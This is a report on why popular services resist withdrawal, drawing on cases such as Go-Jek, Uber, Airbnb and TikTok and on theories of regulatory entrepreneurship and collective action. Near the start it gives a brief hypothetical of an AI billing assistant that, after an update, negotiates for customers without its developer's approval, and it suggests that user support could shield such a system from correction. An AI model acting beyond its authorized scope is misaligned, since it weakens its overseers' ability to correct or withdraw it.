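# How popular benefits weaken the will to correct an unauthorized technology

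## Unauthorized systems and businesses built on changing the law

Some technologies come into wide use without the permission they need. Their makers may lack a licence, the law may forbid the service, or the organisation responsible for a system may never have approved the way people use it. Authorities can usually order such a system to be shut down, but if many people already depend on it, they would lose something they value, and officials may become unwilling to use their legal power. Scholars have studied this pattern mostly in companies such as Uber and Airbnb. It is also relevant to artificial intelligence, because a system might help its users a great deal while pursuing goals its developers did not intend.

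Indonesia banned app-based motorcycle taxis and reversed the ban in about a day. Its transport ministry announced the ban on Thursday 17 December 2015. The biggest service, Go-Jek, had 200,000 drivers and eight million customers, according to Antara News, the national news agency. KiniBiz's *Indonesia reverses stance on ride-hailing services ban* also lists Uber, several Grab services and Go-Jek's food delivery among the banned services. The ministry relied on a 2009 traffic law and a later regulation. A senior ministry official, quoted by the news site Coconuts, explained that public transport vehicles on land needed at least three wheels, legal approval and the right permits. The minister, Ignasius Jonan, had signed the letter setting out the ban some weeks before (reports differ between 9 and 19 November) and sent it to the police and the provincial governors.

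By Friday morning the hashtag #SaveGojek was trending on Indonesian Twitter. President Joko Widodo then publicly rebuked his minister. "Don't let the people be burdened because of regulations," he wrote on Twitter, according to a Reuters report in The Borneo Post. He told journalists at the palace in Bogor, "Who makes the regulation? It's us," according to the Cabinet Secretariat's *“Gojek Should not be Banned,” Presiden Joko Widodo Says* (2015). That same day Jonan let the services continue as a "temporary solution" until the country had good public transport. He also now said that his letter had only reminded the police about illegal transport and had never been a ban, according to The Jakarta Post's *Jokowi defends ride-hailing apps as Transportation Ministry withdraws ban* (2015).

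Go-Jek's founder, Nadiem Makarim, credited the victory mostly to "the public's voice" in a message to users, which appears in The Jakarta Post's *Go-Jek praises Jokowi for withdrawing ban* (2015). But he had good reason to flatter them, and the president had been friendly to the company before the hashtag campaign began. He had invited dozens of Go-Jek drivers to lunch at the palace and had taken Makarim along on a state visit to the United States that October. An Indonesian political analyst told Reuters that the affair mainly showed that the president could not fully control his ministers. The best evidence that users influenced the decision comes from the cabinet secretary, who said that the president had stepped in because the number of people using the service had grown so large, and cited the 200,000 drivers. The number of people involved probably mattered, and the president's sympathies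 probably made the reversal quick, but a single day's events aren't enough to separate the two effects.

Even the chairman of Indonesia's consumer foundation, whose job was to speak for people like Go-Jek's passengers, called the reversal a "tragedy" for public policy because the president had put pressure ahead of the rules.

Jonan's temporary permission was meant to last until parliament revised the 2009 law. Almost eleven years later, on 8 October 2026, the government and the House of Representatives launched a presidential regulation on the services, according to Antara News' *Indonesia launches regulation on online motorcycle taxi services* (2026). Parliament had still not finished revising the law that month; Republika's *Aturan Ojol dan Taksi Online Masuk Revisi UU LLAJ, Target Rampung 2026* (2026) gave 2026 as the target.

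### Four grades of "unauthorized"

In this report, an unauthorized system is a technology operating without the permission it needs from the law, a regulator or the organisation responsible for it. This definition covers quite different situations, so it helps to sort them by how clearly permission is missing and who could give it.

In the clearest case, the law forbids the system. France passed a transport law that made UberPop, one of Uber's ride services, illegal. Uber kept the service running in Paris despite police crackdowns, according to *Regulatory Entrepreneurship*, by the American law professors Barry and Pollman (2016).

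A second grade is the legal gray area, where both sides can argue that the law supports them. DraftKings and FanDuel, two American websites that run paid fantasy sports contests for prizes, operated in 45 states in the autumn of 2015 and stayed out of the other five, where the law looked unfavorable. That November, New York's attorney general ordered them to stop and called their business a scheme to evade the law. Both companies sued, and DraftKings described itself in its petition as part of a lawful industry. Companies sometimes create such gray areas deliberately. Barry and Pollman point out that a company with a new business model can nearly always claim that legislators never considered it, because the model did not exist when they wrote the rules. The company can then treat even a broadly worded prohibition as an open question.

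Go-Jek belongs to the third grade, systems permitted for one use that people put to another. Jonan objected to motorcycles carrying paying passengers, but said, "If motorcycles are used as a mode of private transport, it is okay." A similar case falls outside the definition. American law exempts some homeowners who rent out a room from the ban on housing discrimination. Biber, Light and colleagues (2017) argue in *Regulating Business Innovation as Policy Disruption* that Airbnb expanded this small exemption to a vast scale, and cite evidence that many of its hosts choose guests in discriminatory ways. This may well defeat the purpose of the rule. But hosts covered by the exemption have permission to do this, so on this point they are not unauthorized.

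For the fourth grade, suppose that a developer builds an AI assistant to answer customers' questions about their phone bills. After an update, the assistant also starts bargaining with other companies on the customers' behalf, and they are delighted with the money it saves them. No law forbids this, but the developer, which is responsible for the system, did not approve it.

That last case comes close to what AI researchers mean by misalignment. An AI system is misaligned if its behaviour or goals differ from what its developers and the public intended. Being misaligned is different from being unauthorized, because a system can have every permit and still be misaligned. It can also break the law while doing exactly what its makers want. Go-Jek's app, for example, did what Makarim built it to do. The four grades also don't settle whether a system is legitimate, meaning whether it operates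 rightfully, since a law can be bad and a popular service can still do harm.

### Correction, and the will to carry it out

Correcting a system means changing it to remove a flaw. The change can be a small repair, a restriction, a replacement or, at the far end, withdrawal, which means taking the system out of use. Jonan began with withdrawal, but the president asked the ministry to guide the services so that passengers would be safe, which was a milder correction. People who write about Go-Jek as a simple defeat for regulation tend to miss this distinction. The will to withdraw the service collapsed in a day, but some will to correct it remained. The milder correction was slow. Passenger safety had been Jonan's stated worry in 2015, and in October 2026 a later transport minister was still asking the app companies to check that their drivers' vehicles met safety standards (CNN Indonesia,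 *Menhub Minta Aplikator Awasi Keselamatan Kendaraan Ojol*, 2026).

The will to correct a system is the readiness of those who could correct it to do so. It is separate from their ability, which has a legal side and a technical or practical side. In Jakarta, there was little doubt about legal ability, since the cabinet secretary confirmed that the ban lay within the transport minister's authority. Practical ability was less clear. "If we ban them, it will be impossible for us to arrest them," said Jakarta's deputy governor, Djarot Syaiful Hidayat. He may have meant that the police could not catch 200,000 drivers, which would be a limit on ability. He also thought that the city needed the service, which points to a lack of will. A rough test is whether the authority would go ahead if enforcement took no money or effort. The president's statements that day suggest that he would not have. Real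 cases will often be mixed, because a large number of users makes enforcement both harder and less attractive.

If a ban failed because the government could no longer enforce it, more inspectors or better technical controls might have saved it, but they would not have changed the mind of a president who believed that people needed the service.

### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described a problem of timing now called the Collingridge dilemma, or the dilemma of control. Early in a technology's life, people can still control it, but they do not know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time those effects are plain, control has become "costly and slow", a phrase Genus and Stirling quote from him in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*.

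Collingridge thought some control was still possible. Much of his work concerns what he called corrigibility, the ease with which people can correct a decision about technology after it proves mistaken. He wanted societies to keep several technical options open so that they didn't depend on one. He preferred many small units to a few very large ones that need specialised and expensive infrastructure, and he thought decision-makers should manage entrenchment as it develops. Genus and Stirling fairly complain that the literature on responsible innovation constantly cites the dilemma but engages much less with these ideas.

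Only half of the dilemma fits Go-Jek. Motorcycle taxis had waited for passengers at Indonesian street corners long before the app, so the ministry did not need to see Go-Jek grow to learn that motorcycles are less safe than cars. Coconuts pointed out at the time that the government had never banned the traditional drivers nationwide. Perhaps the ministry did not know how fast an app would multiply this old and tolerated practice, but it had little to learn about the harm the practice did.

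The other half fits very well. Removing Go-Jek would have reduced drivers' incomes and disrupted passengers' journeys, and the government faced political anger over this. It did not have to deal with the sunk capital often associated with entrenchment, such as power stations, pipelines or railway gauges. By October 2026 the transport minister, Dudy Purwagandhi, took the services' existence as given. In Shangbao Indonesia's *交通部长称应用程序交通规定 纳入道路交通与运输法修订案* (2026) he argues that the state cannot leave services that have already grown up in society without adequate oversight. Eleven years earlier his predecessor had drawn the opposite conclusion from their lack of legal standing.

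### Regulatory entrepreneurship

Barry and Pollman describe companies that build a business on the trap authorities fall into in Collingridge's dilemma. They use the term "regulatory entrepreneurship" for going into a line of business when a significant part of the plan is to get the law changed. Tesla, which began in 2003, is a clear example. Many American states forbade carmakers to sell directly to customers. Tesla's founders knew they needed those laws to change, because they had decided from the start that independent dealers would have little reason to promote electric cars.

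The definition of a regulatory entrepreneur applies to a line of business, not a whole company, so Google was one in self-driving cars even though its search engine needed no legal change. The change also need not be to the text of the law. It is enough for the regulator to commit credibly to not enforcing it. Jonan's 2015 permission was roughly this kind of change, since the statute stayed the same and the drivers kept working.

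Barry and Pollman find that these companies use three newer tactics besides hiring lobbyists and well-connected directors. The first is to enter the market before asking permission. The company relies on the most favourable reading of the law it can find, and whether that reading is correct is not its main concern. Early on, Uber reportedly ignored an order to stop from transport regulators in San Francisco, its first city. The investor Marc Andreessen recalled a lawyer's advice that bitcoin, the digital currency, might count as a currency, a commodity and a security all at once, so regulators would fight over who was in charge and investors could "sneak through the fight".

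The next step is to grow fast enough to become "too big to ban". Yishan Wong, a former chief executive of Reddit, explained how this would work for Airbnb. Hotels would have to notice the threat, a debate would have to take place, and someone would have to propose, amend, pass and enforce new rules. That would probably take longer than Airbnb needed to establish itself, and by then the majority would have shifted to its side. Wong also defended the practice on principle, as a case of law following the will of the people. Such growth can be worth losing money for. Uber at times cut its fares so far that it was in effect paying people to ride, and according to one report it had operating losses of $470 million on revenues of $410 million. Those figures would be alarming in an ordinary business, but part of Uber's money went toward gaining riders who would complain if an official took the service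 away.

Finally, the company calls on its users. When Virginia's motor vehicle department ordered Uber to cease operating, Uber sent its customers there the contact details of the official involved, who normally attracted no attention. Hundreds wrote to him, and he spent the weekend answering. Uber also hired lobbyists. Within 48 hours the state's transport secretary had told the department to leave the drivers alone, and Uber received a temporary permit some weeks later. It used the same method on a larger scale against New York's mayor in 2015. Political scientists would recognise this as a form of platform power, the influence a company has because many consumers reach goods, services or information through it.

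Barry and Pollman are most interested in the fact that these users were unorganised before the company called on them. Politicians who want to change a law usually bring together existing groups, such as trade associations, unions and churches. Uber had no existing citizens' group for taxi deregulation to call on, and Airbnb had no association of short-term landlords. Plenty of people would have gained from looser rules, but each would have gained only a little, so none had much reason to organise, while taxi owners had a great deal to lose and were already organised. The companies found the scattered beneficiaries and made it nearly effortless for them to act. People who gain from a system and are ready to defend it are a constituency. In these cases the service creates the constituency as a by-product, and the company can reach its members directly because it holds the mailing list.

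### When it should work

According to Barry and Pollman, only some companies can do this. The user base has to grow quickly and cheaply, which is possible with software but not for an advertising agency that tailors its work to each client. The company also has to be able to reach its users and persuade them to act. Frequent contact helps, and so does knowing where users live, because legislators pay more attention to their own voters. People act more readily when the service touches their identity or meets a serious need, such as an Uber driver's need for income.

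The mix of users also matters. Barry and Pollman draw on research by the political scientist Martin Gilens, who found that American policy is hard to change and that the chances are best when high earners want the change. A company therefore gains from having affluent customers, but also from having poorer ones, whose stories win sympathy. Airbnb had both in San Francisco in November 2015, when the city voted on Proposition F, a measure to restrict short-term rentals. Airbnb's side ran advertisements featuring hosts who rented out space to support elderly parents or pay for childcare, and some 2,000 volunteers knocked on doors. Voters rejected the measure by ten points. But television stations aired more than 120 minutes of advertising against the measure for every minute in favor, so we can't tell from the result how much the users contributed and how much the money did.

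Whether a company can build a business on changing a law also depends on the law. A company can treat a fine as an expense, but in some American states running an unlicensed money transfer business is a felony that carries prison, and payment companies have been noticeably more cautious there. Cities and states change their rules faster than a national legislature does, campaigns there cost less, and a company that loses in one city can try another. Users can also pressure a mayor or a legislator far more easily than a judge, especially one with a lifetime appointment.

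The failures fit this reasonably well. Napster, the music-sharing program, had an enormous and enthusiastic following, and the lawsuit against it brought in more users. But its popularity didn't help in a federal court applying national copyright law, and Napster went bankrupt. Aereo, which streamed broadcast television over the internet, lost in the Supreme Court and then failed to get relief from Congress or the regulator. There are exceptions, such as the makers of video recorders, who won their copyright case in the Supreme Court.

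Still, this theory is drawn from well-known companies, nearly all of them American, and largely from press reports about them. Barry and Pollman do not count the firms that tried the strategy and disappeared, so their cases cannot be used to calculate a success rate. Go-Jek provides a small test from outside the sample. Its business fits the theory, with an app in daily use, millions of passengers, and drivers whose livelihoods were at stake. Its legal situation fits only partly. The law was national, which should have made the strategy harder, but the decision fell to an elected president, which should have made it easier. Jonan's suggestion that people challenge the 2009 law in court would have moved the dispute to where eight million customers had the least influence.

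Go-Jek meets Barry and Pollman's definition of a regulatory entrepreneur only if Makarim planned from the start to change the law, and the news reports of December 2015 don't establish whether he did. The public uproar did not depend on his plans, since a popular service can acquire defenders without anybody intending it.

Barry and Pollman are "cautiously optimistic" that all this is good for the public. Some laws protect a few incumbents at everyone else's expense, and some people suspected this in Jakarta too. *GO-JEK* (Pepinsky, 2015), a blog post from the day of the ban, relayed reports that the real grievance was over vehicle inspections, which traditional operators had to pay for and the app services avoided. Shares in taxi companies soared the next morning. Barry and Pollman treat popular support as a decent sign that a legal change is an improvement, but with exceptions that are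 important here. Voters may support a change that harms people elsewhere, as when a town relaxes its limits on polluting a river that flows on to other cities. They may also lack the information to see what they are giving up, or fail to look after their own interests, which is the usual argument for restricting gambling. The legal changes a company wins also tend to favour that company. The New Jersey law that let Tesla sell directly allowed it four dealerships and covered only makers of zero-emission cars with a state licence from before 2014, which in practice meant only Tesla.

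### Arbitrage, lobbying and civil disobedience

Three other ways of dealing with an unwelcome law resemble regulatory entrepreneurship. The closest is regulatory arbitrage, in which the parties change the form of a transaction but not its substance, so that a more lenient rule applies. Biber and colleagues supply a good test case, a hypothetical taxi company that announces it is no longer a taxi company. It has sold its cars to its drivers and dispatches them through an app, but it still sets the fares and takes a cut. They point out that this company would be Uber. The ride is the same as before, so the change looks like pure arbitrage.

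On the most natural reading, arbitrage and regulatory entrepreneurship differ in what the company needs to happen next. A company engaged in arbitrage profits from a gap in the rules and does best if the rules stay as they are. The imaginary taxi company is in that position for as long as regulators accept its announcement. Once they reject it, the company must either comply or get the rules changed. If it had planned all along to get them changed, it was a regulatory entrepreneur from the start.

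Ordinary lobbying differs in its starting point. American carmakers, for example, have long fought stricter fuel standards to defend a business that was already legal and profitable. Barry and Pollman call Federal Express perhaps a border case. It began in 1971 with no plan to change the law and tried to work within the existing air cargo rules. When that failed, it lobbied hard for deregulation from 1976 and got it in 1977, with help from a sympathetic chief regulator and from its largest competitor, which had switched sides. Because the company had no such plan when it entered the business, this counts as lobbying under the strict wording of their definition, but by 1976 its prospects depended on changing the law as much as Tesla's later did.

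The most flattering comparison for the companies is with civil disobedience. Philosophers usually define this as an open and conscientious breach of the law, meant to change a law or policy, by people who are prepared to take the punishment. In Paris, Uber broke the law openly, even advertising UberPop on the radio, and it wanted the law to change. But it also paid its drivers' fines. The head of Uber France described the message to drivers as "If you get fined, come to us and we'll support you." The penalty therefore fell on a company seeking profit rather than on the drivers who broke the law. Uber was also not always open. Biber and colleagues note that for several years it ran a tool called Greyball, which sent phantom cars to people it had identified as local regulators.

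## How benefits create a group that opposes withdrawal

People often fight harder to keep a service than they would have fought to get it. The riders who wrote to defend Uber in Virginia, for example, had not organised to bring it there. Psychologists, economists and political scientists explain this in different ways, and each explanation implies that different people are likely to defend a system.

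### Loss aversion and policy feedback

Loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size, may partly explain why people who benefit from a technology oppose its withdrawal. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky made the idea famous, and in experiments losses often weigh about twice as much as equal gains. In one experiment, which Kahneman ran with two economists, people who had just received a coffee mug wanted about seven dollars to give it up, while people without a mug offered about three.

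Suppose a new ride service saves a commuter ten dollars a week. Before it launches, she would put about ten dollars' worth of effort into getting it approved. A year later she treats the cheaper ride as normal, so a ban feels like a loss. If losses weigh twice as much as equal gains, she would work as hard to prevent the ban as she would to gain twenty dollars, even though the service hasn't improved. If loss aversion explains her behaviour, people who already use a system should defend it more strongly than people who would benefit equally but haven't tried it. Existing users should also mind losing it much less if they get a good substitute first.

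But the taxi driver whose income falls is also averse to losses. And the commuter may have a more practical reason to object. If she sold her car because the service existed, its withdrawal leaves her worse off than before the launch. Some people also resent being told to give anything up, a reaction psychologists call reactance. Politicians can't easily tell these motives apart, because they all produce angry voters.

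The commuter who sold her car is an example of what political scientists call policy feedback, in which a policy changes people's circumstances and so changes the politics of the policy. The political scientist Paul Pierson used the idea to explain why Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher cut the welfare state less than they wanted to. Existing programmes had created large groups of beneficiaries and organisations that spoke for them. Pierson thought policy feedback worked partly through material incentives, as people made plans and investments that were only worthwhile if the policy lasted, and partly through ideas, as people came to see a benefit as something they were owed.

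The economist Ciccone (2001) adds in *Resistance to Reform* that people who opposed a reform can become its defenders. In his model, a reform makes one kind of work pay better relative to another. Some workers who would have voted against the reform move into that work once it passes, and then vote to keep the reform. A taxi driver might oppose Uber's arrival, sign up to drive for it a year later when the taxi trade has shrunk, and then oppose a ban. The driver could be worse off than before Uber came and still have good reason to defend it. Ciccone also discusses work by Stephen Coate and Stephen Morris, in which firms' efforts to profit from a policy help preserve it even when it makes voters in general worse off.

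Pierson's cases are government programmes. Unlike a pensioner, who has a legal claim to a pension, Go-Jek's drivers had, at best, a minister's temporary permission. People who know that a service might vanish may invest less in it. If policy feedback operates here, the strongest defenders should be those who changed their lives most, such as a driver who gave up another job, and a government that acts early should meet less resistance.

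### The transitional gains trap

Some people defend a system that never made them better off. In *The Transitional Gains Trap*, Tullock (1975) noticed that many government schemes seemed to do little for the industries they favoured, but ending them would have caused those industries large losses.

New York's taxi medallions, the licences cabs need to pick up passengers in the street, are an example. Suppose limited competition lets each medallion earn an extra $50,000 a year, and investors accept a 5 percent return. The price of a medallion will then rise to about $1 million, since 5 percent of $1 million is $50,000. The original holders make a fortune, but someone who buys a medallion later pays the full $1 million and earns only an ordinary return. If the city then abolishes medallions, she loses $1 million even though she never made an unusual profit. According to the Manhattan Institute,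 one medallion actually sold for $1.26 million, and medallion values rose by more than 2,700 percent between 1975 and 2013.

Kay (2004) concluded that New York could no longer deregulate its cabs, because this would wipe out the savings of drivers who owned their medallions. Phasing the system out wouldn't help much, since nobody wants to buy an asset that is certain to lose value. Dublin partly avoided the problem by giving new licences to established operators, who could then sell them to newcomers. Kay, writing before Uber, called the harm from such schemes irreversible. The medallion market nearly collapsed once ride-hailing arrived, and lenders foreclosed on many owners, according to Living Economics, an educational website. The owners' potential losses may have deterred the city from abolishing medallions, but ride-hailing companies were able to compete without medallions.

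The trap requires an asset that people can buy and sell, at a price that already includes the future benefits. A free app has no such asset. A driver who borrows to buy a motorcycle can recover some of the money by selling it, even if the app disappears. So this mechanism should matter most where latecomers have paid a high price to get in, and hardly at all where joining is free.

### Organising many people with small stakes

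Even if everyone who uses a system wants to keep it, they may do nothing to defend it. The economist Mancur Olson explained why in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose a ban on a ride service would cost a million riders $20 a year each, or $20 million in all, and bring a thousand taxi owners $10,000 each, or $10 million in all. The riders together have twice as much at stake, but a rider who spends an hour writing to the mayor barely changes the odds. If other people's letters save the service, she keeps her cheap rides whether or not she wrote, so she has a reason to leave the work to them. A taxi owner with $10,000 at stake has a reason to help pay for a lobbyist, and a thousand owners can keep track of who hasn't paid. Stigler (1971), in *The theory of economic regulation*, likewise tried to explain how relatively small groups obtain regulation that suits them.

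Olson thought that large groups could overcome this problem by coercing members or by giving them something that non-members didn't get. An app offers another way by making it almost effortless to take part. *Are We All Amazon Primed?* (Culpepper and Thelen, 2020) describes how Uber, when it faced unwelcome rules, often added a tab to its app that let riders register their disapproval with the city government at the push of a button. In its 2017 terms and conditions, Uber warned users that it might use their information to tell them about elections and referendums related to its services. Calling on users in this way is a technique of regulatory entrepreneurship, and Olson's argument helps explain why it works.

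Pushing a button in an app takes ten seconds and writing a letter takes an hour, so mild annoyance is enough to make somebody push the button, even though it is no more likely to change the result. We should expect app campaigns to produce many participants, most of whom don't care very much. The company also controls what their messages say. A politician who understands this has good reason to give a thousand app messages less weight than a thousand letters.

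In 2015, India's telecoms regulator held public consultations while Facebook was promoting Free Basics, a free but restricted set of internet services. Facebook spent $45 million on a publicity campaign and urged its users to send comments in support. The regulator complained that this was turning its consultation into a "crudely majoritarian and orchestrated opinion poll", and in February 2016 it ruled against the service. Facebook's opponents, a loose coalition of technology workers and young professionals, had also urged people to comment and had used viral videos. Easy organising helps anyone with a following, but a company that already has its users on an app starts with an advantage.

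### Platform power, and when users desert a company

Culpepper and Thelen think that a large platform can influence politicians even when its users do nothing. Political scientists already called lobbying and donations instrumental power, and the fear that a company will invest elsewhere structural power. Neither fits Google or Facebook very well. Both companies spend heavily on lobbying, but they employ relatively few people, and nobody expects them to stop investing in their platforms because of a new rule. Culpepper and Thelen argue that politicians hold back from regulating these platforms because they expect voters to be angry if a service they use every day gets worse.

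Amazon's customers both like the company and rely on it, so they tend to side with it against the state. Affection or dependence alone wouldn't be enough. People love Lego but can do without it, while they depend on their electricity company without loving it and want the state to keep its prices down. In a 2020 interview with Good Authority, a political science site, Thelen added that American conditions make the alliance between company and customers especially strong. Regulation is split among many authorities, unions are weak, and competition law favours companies that keep prices low.

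The polls in their article show goodwill toward technology companies. In a 2018 international survey, 74 percent of people trusted technology businesses to do what is right, and no other industry scored above 62 percent. In an American survey that year, 56 percent wanted technology companies to restrict false information online, while 39 percent wanted the government to do it. But the polls don't measure whether politicians held back, which is very hard to observe because nobody reports on bills that politicians were too nervous to propose.

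Culpepper and Thelen expect users to lose their loyalty to a company when an issue sets their interests directly against the company's. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that American and British intelligence agencies had been collecting data through the big platforms. Europeans began to see those companies as partners in surveillance, and the public anger helped strengthen a European privacy law that was already in draft. After the 2018 scandal over Cambridge Analytica and Facebook users' data, California's legislature took a sweeping privacy law from draft to passage in a week.

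Culpepper and Thelen also expect users to turn against a platform when they start to think as citizens rather than consumers. Danish unions brought about this shift in their fight against Uber by focusing on tax evasion and the welfare state. A Japanese experiment that Culpepper and Thelen cite provides some evidence for the idea, since prompting people to think of themselves as consumers raised support for free trade by up to nine percent. Amazon's customers, however, are unlikely to turn against it over harsh warehouse conditions, because those conditions help make their deliveries fast and cheap.

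To protect a platform, loyal users also have to vote in the place that regulates it. Most Airbnb guests live outside the city they are visiting, which is one reason mayors have regulated Airbnb more strictly than Uber. Airbnb responded by taking its case to the European Commission, where it could claim to speak for travellers across Europe. Courts and competition authorities are less exposed to pressure from voters, and Culpepper and Thelen expect any lasting limits on platforms to come from these bodies, since consumers' anger tends to fade.

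This account's weakness is that it can explain almost any result after the fact. If a company wins, one can conclude that its users were loyal, and if it loses, that something made them think as citizens. Culpepper and Thelen acknowledge that platform power is too recent for a systematic test, and they use their cases as illustrations. A fair test would need a case that arose after they wrote.

### Votes before and after a launch

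All the mechanisms so far assume that people know what a system does for them, but often they can't know until they have lived with it. Fernandez and Rodrik (1991), in *Resistance to Reform*, show that this uncertainty alone can lead a majority to oppose a change beforehand and support it afterward, even if everyone is rational and nobody is averse to losses or risks. They wanted to explain why business in South Korea, Taiwan, Chile and Turkey had opposed freer trade until authoritarian governments imposed it, and had then become its strongest defender. They argued that many firms could not tell beforehand whether they would gain.

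Imagine 100 people voting on whether to allow a new system. Forty know that they will gain 1 each. The other sixty know that twenty of them will gain 1 and forty will lose 2, but not who will be in which group. Each of the sixty therefore has a one-third chance of gaining 1 and a two-thirds chance of losing 2, and expects on average to lose 1:

(1/3 × 1) − (2/3 × 2) = −1

All sixty vote no, and the system loses by 60 to 40.

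Now suppose the company launches without asking, and everyone finds out whether they gained or lost. The twenty who gained unexpectedly join the forty who always knew they would gain, so a vote on keeping the system now passes by 60 to 40. Yet the sixty winners have gained 60 in total and the forty losers have lost 80, so the group is worse off by 20.

If winners instead gain 5 and losers lose 4, an uncertain voter still expects to lose 1, since a third of 5 minus two-thirds of 4 is −1. Both votes come out as before, but the system now makes the group better off by 140.

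| | Gains of 1, losses of 2 | Gains of 5, losses of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| What each uncertain voter expects | −1 | −1 |
| Vote before launch | 60–40 against | 60–40 against |
| Vote after launch | 60–40 for keeping it | 60–40 for keeping it |
| Total effect on all 100 | −20 | +140 |

The later majority therefore doesn't show whether the launch was a good idea. A company that launches without permission skips the first vote, much as the authoritarian governments did, and can then point to the second. Critics who stopped the launch would have been right in the left-hand column but would have blocked something valuable in the right-hand one.

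The vote before the launch is no better a guide, because it too is the same in both columns. It would have been reliable if all 100 people had been equally uncertain. Each would then have had a 60 percent chance of winning, and would have expected to lose 0.2 with the smaller gains and to gain 1.4 with the larger ones, so everybody would have voted against the harmful system and for the good one. Ciccone makes this point in his reply to Fernandez and Rodrik, using an example in which nobody knows whether they will gain or lose and people vote for a policy exactly when it raises total income. The early vote gives the wrong result in the right-hand column because forty people already know that they will win, and the other sixty ignore those people's gains when they vote.

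Launching first doesn't guarantee majority support either. In another of Fernandez and Rodrik's examples, rescaled to 100 voters, ten people are sure to gain 0.3. Of the other ninety, twenty will gain 0.3 and seventy will lose 0.067. These ninety don't know which group they are in, but each expects a small gain on average, so everyone votes yes. Once the seventy discover their losses, the vote to keep the reform fails by 70 to 30, although its total effect is positive. Fernandez and Rodrik use this to explain why societies tend to stick with what they have, since people can reverse a reform that disappoints them but never learn who would have gained from one they reject at the start.

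The model gives each person equal weight, however strongly they feel. If political influence matched the amounts at stake, the forty losers in the left-hand column, with a combined loss of 80, would outweigh the sixty winners, with a combined gain of 60. Real politics falls somewhere in between, so it matters how easily each side can organise. The company can usually contact the winners through its app, while the losers may not even know each other. Promises of compensation may not solve the problem either. In the right-hand column, the winners could compensate every loser in full and still have 140 left over, but once the system is running they have a majority and no need to keep their word.

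### TikTok in the United States

TikTok, the short-video app, is a hard test of some of these ideas. It grew legally, so for most of its existence it was not an unauthorized system. American politicians objected to its Chinese owner, ByteDance, because they feared the Chinese government could obtain users' data or influence what they watched. On 5 March 2024, the leaders of a special House committee on China introduced a bill to force ByteDance to sell TikTok.

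Two days later, hours before another House committee was due to vote on the bill, TikTok showed users a pop-up asking them to phone their representatives and "tell them to vote NO" (Semafor, 2024). A notification said that the government was about to strip "170 million Americans" of their right to free expression (Fortune, 2024). Some users said they had to press the call button or restart the app to close the message, although TikTok denied this. Platformer's *A new TikTok ban gains steam* notes that Uber, Facebook, Google and Netflix had also put calls to action in their apps.

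Some offices reported up to 50 calls, and some shut off their phones. That afternoon the committee approved the bill 50 to 0, a result that Axios' *Furious Congress plows forward with TikTok bill after user revolt* (2024) linked to lawmakers' anger. In the House China Select Committee's *Gallagher, Krishnamoorthi Issue Statement on TikTok's Intimidation Campaign* (2024), the bill's sponsors accused TikTok of trying to intimidate members and of misrepresenting a forced sale as a ban. The full House passed the bill within a week, and Congress enacted a version of it that April as part of a spending package.

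As the argument about collective action would suggest, the app made it easy to organise people, but the calls did not stop the bill. They may have made things worse for TikTok, because a message that jammed congressional phones in one morning looked like proof to anyone worried that a foreign government could use the app to influence Americans. This backlash may not have mattered much, though. The bill had sponsors in both parties from the start, and a unanimous vote suggests that most members had already made up their minds. The calls were also a weak signal. If 170 million users were spread evenly, each House district would have about 390,000, so even several hundred calls would represent a tiny share of them.

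The result does not fit Culpepper and Thelen's argument well. National security is just the kind of issue that should make people think as citizens, and the company did lose. But there is little sign that the people who phoned had deserted it. They were defending an app they still liked, and their representatives overruled them. Politicians can evidently stop deferring to a platform's users while those users are still loyal, at least when the owner is foreign and both parties agree that the danger is serious.

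The law barred app stores and hosting services from distributing or updating TikTok after 270 days unless ByteDance completed a "qualified divestiture" (Congressional Research Service, 2024). This required the president to determine that a foreign adversary would no longer control the app or have any operational relationship with it. The committee's version allowed 165 days. The longer period moved the deadline past the November 2024 election. Legislators may have been somewhat nervous about users' reactions, but a sale of this size also takes time. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025 in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), which fits Culpepper and Thelen's expectation that companies have more difficulty influencing judges through their users.

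Then the government didn't enforce the ban. TikTok was offline for less than a day around the deadline and came back when Donald Trump, who was about to take office, promised to delay the ban, which he then did repeatedly. In November 2025 the app was still widely available, as Techdirt's *The TikTok ‘Ban’ Continues To Be One Of The Biggest Turds* (2025) complained. During these months TikTok resembled the clearest kind of unauthorized system, because companies kept distributing it after the law forbade them to. The White House had as much legal power to correct this as before, but less will to use it.

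Trump had tried to ban TikTok in his first term, but by October 2024 he appeared to have changed his mind, according to ChinaFile's *Tick Tock for TikTok* (2024). In a television interview that March, he said that many young people would go crazy without it, which is close to what Culpepper and Thelen would predict. He also said that a ban would help Facebook, which he called an enemy of the people. One of the largest Republican donors was also a major investor in ByteDance. The app's popularity, his hostility to Facebook and the donor's interests could each have been enough to change his mind, and his public remarks don't show which one did.

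A later decision suggests that users were not the only influence on the government's TikTok policy. In July 2026 the government again allowed TikTok on its own devices, despite a 2022 law banning it there, as Combs (2026) reported in *Senator says US DOJ's TikTok decision is 'deeply concerning'*. Few voters lose anything when a civil servant can't install TikTok on a work phone, so fear of a popular backlash can hardly explain the change. It probably reflects the administration's own view of the app and its new owners.

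Those owners had taken over in January 2026. Under a deal signed the month before, Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and MGX of Abu Dhabi together hold 45 percent of a new American company, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2025). ByteDance keeps 19.9 percent. Fortune (2026) notes that the arrangement largely follows Project Texas, ByteDance's 2023 offer to store American data in the country and let officials inspect its code. Politicians had found that offer inadequate, and the main difference now is who owns the company.

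Almost nothing changed for users. Masnick (2026), in *Government Lawyers Say Trump Admin Can Use TikTok Again*, notes that people never had to switch to a new app and that most seem to have accepted the arrangement without much fuss. This is what we would expect if people resist losing a benefit and care less about who provides it. It fits loss aversion and ordinary self-interest equally well. The case also shows that a correction can go through after a threatened withdrawal has stalled, provided that users keep what they value. It is unclear whether this correction fixed the original problem, and Congress is still asking about Chinese influence over the app. According to Kommersant's *The Information: TikTok вызвали в Конгресс* (2026), TikTok pulled out of an earlier appearance before lawmakers, and its representatives are due at a House committee's round table on 15 December 2026.

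The case offers little support for the transitional gains trap, since people join TikTok for free and don't normally buy their place on it from someone else. Policy feedback is more plausible. SiliconANGLE's *That was a long wait* (2026) reports that the new company counts 7.5 million American businesses among its users, and many of them must have spent years building an audience they couldn't easily take elsewhere. If feedback was strong, these businesses should have made up far more of the callers in March 2024 than people who just liked the videos. The press reports gave the number of calls but didn't identify the callers.

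## Ride-hailing: when withdrawal failed, when it succeeded and who decided

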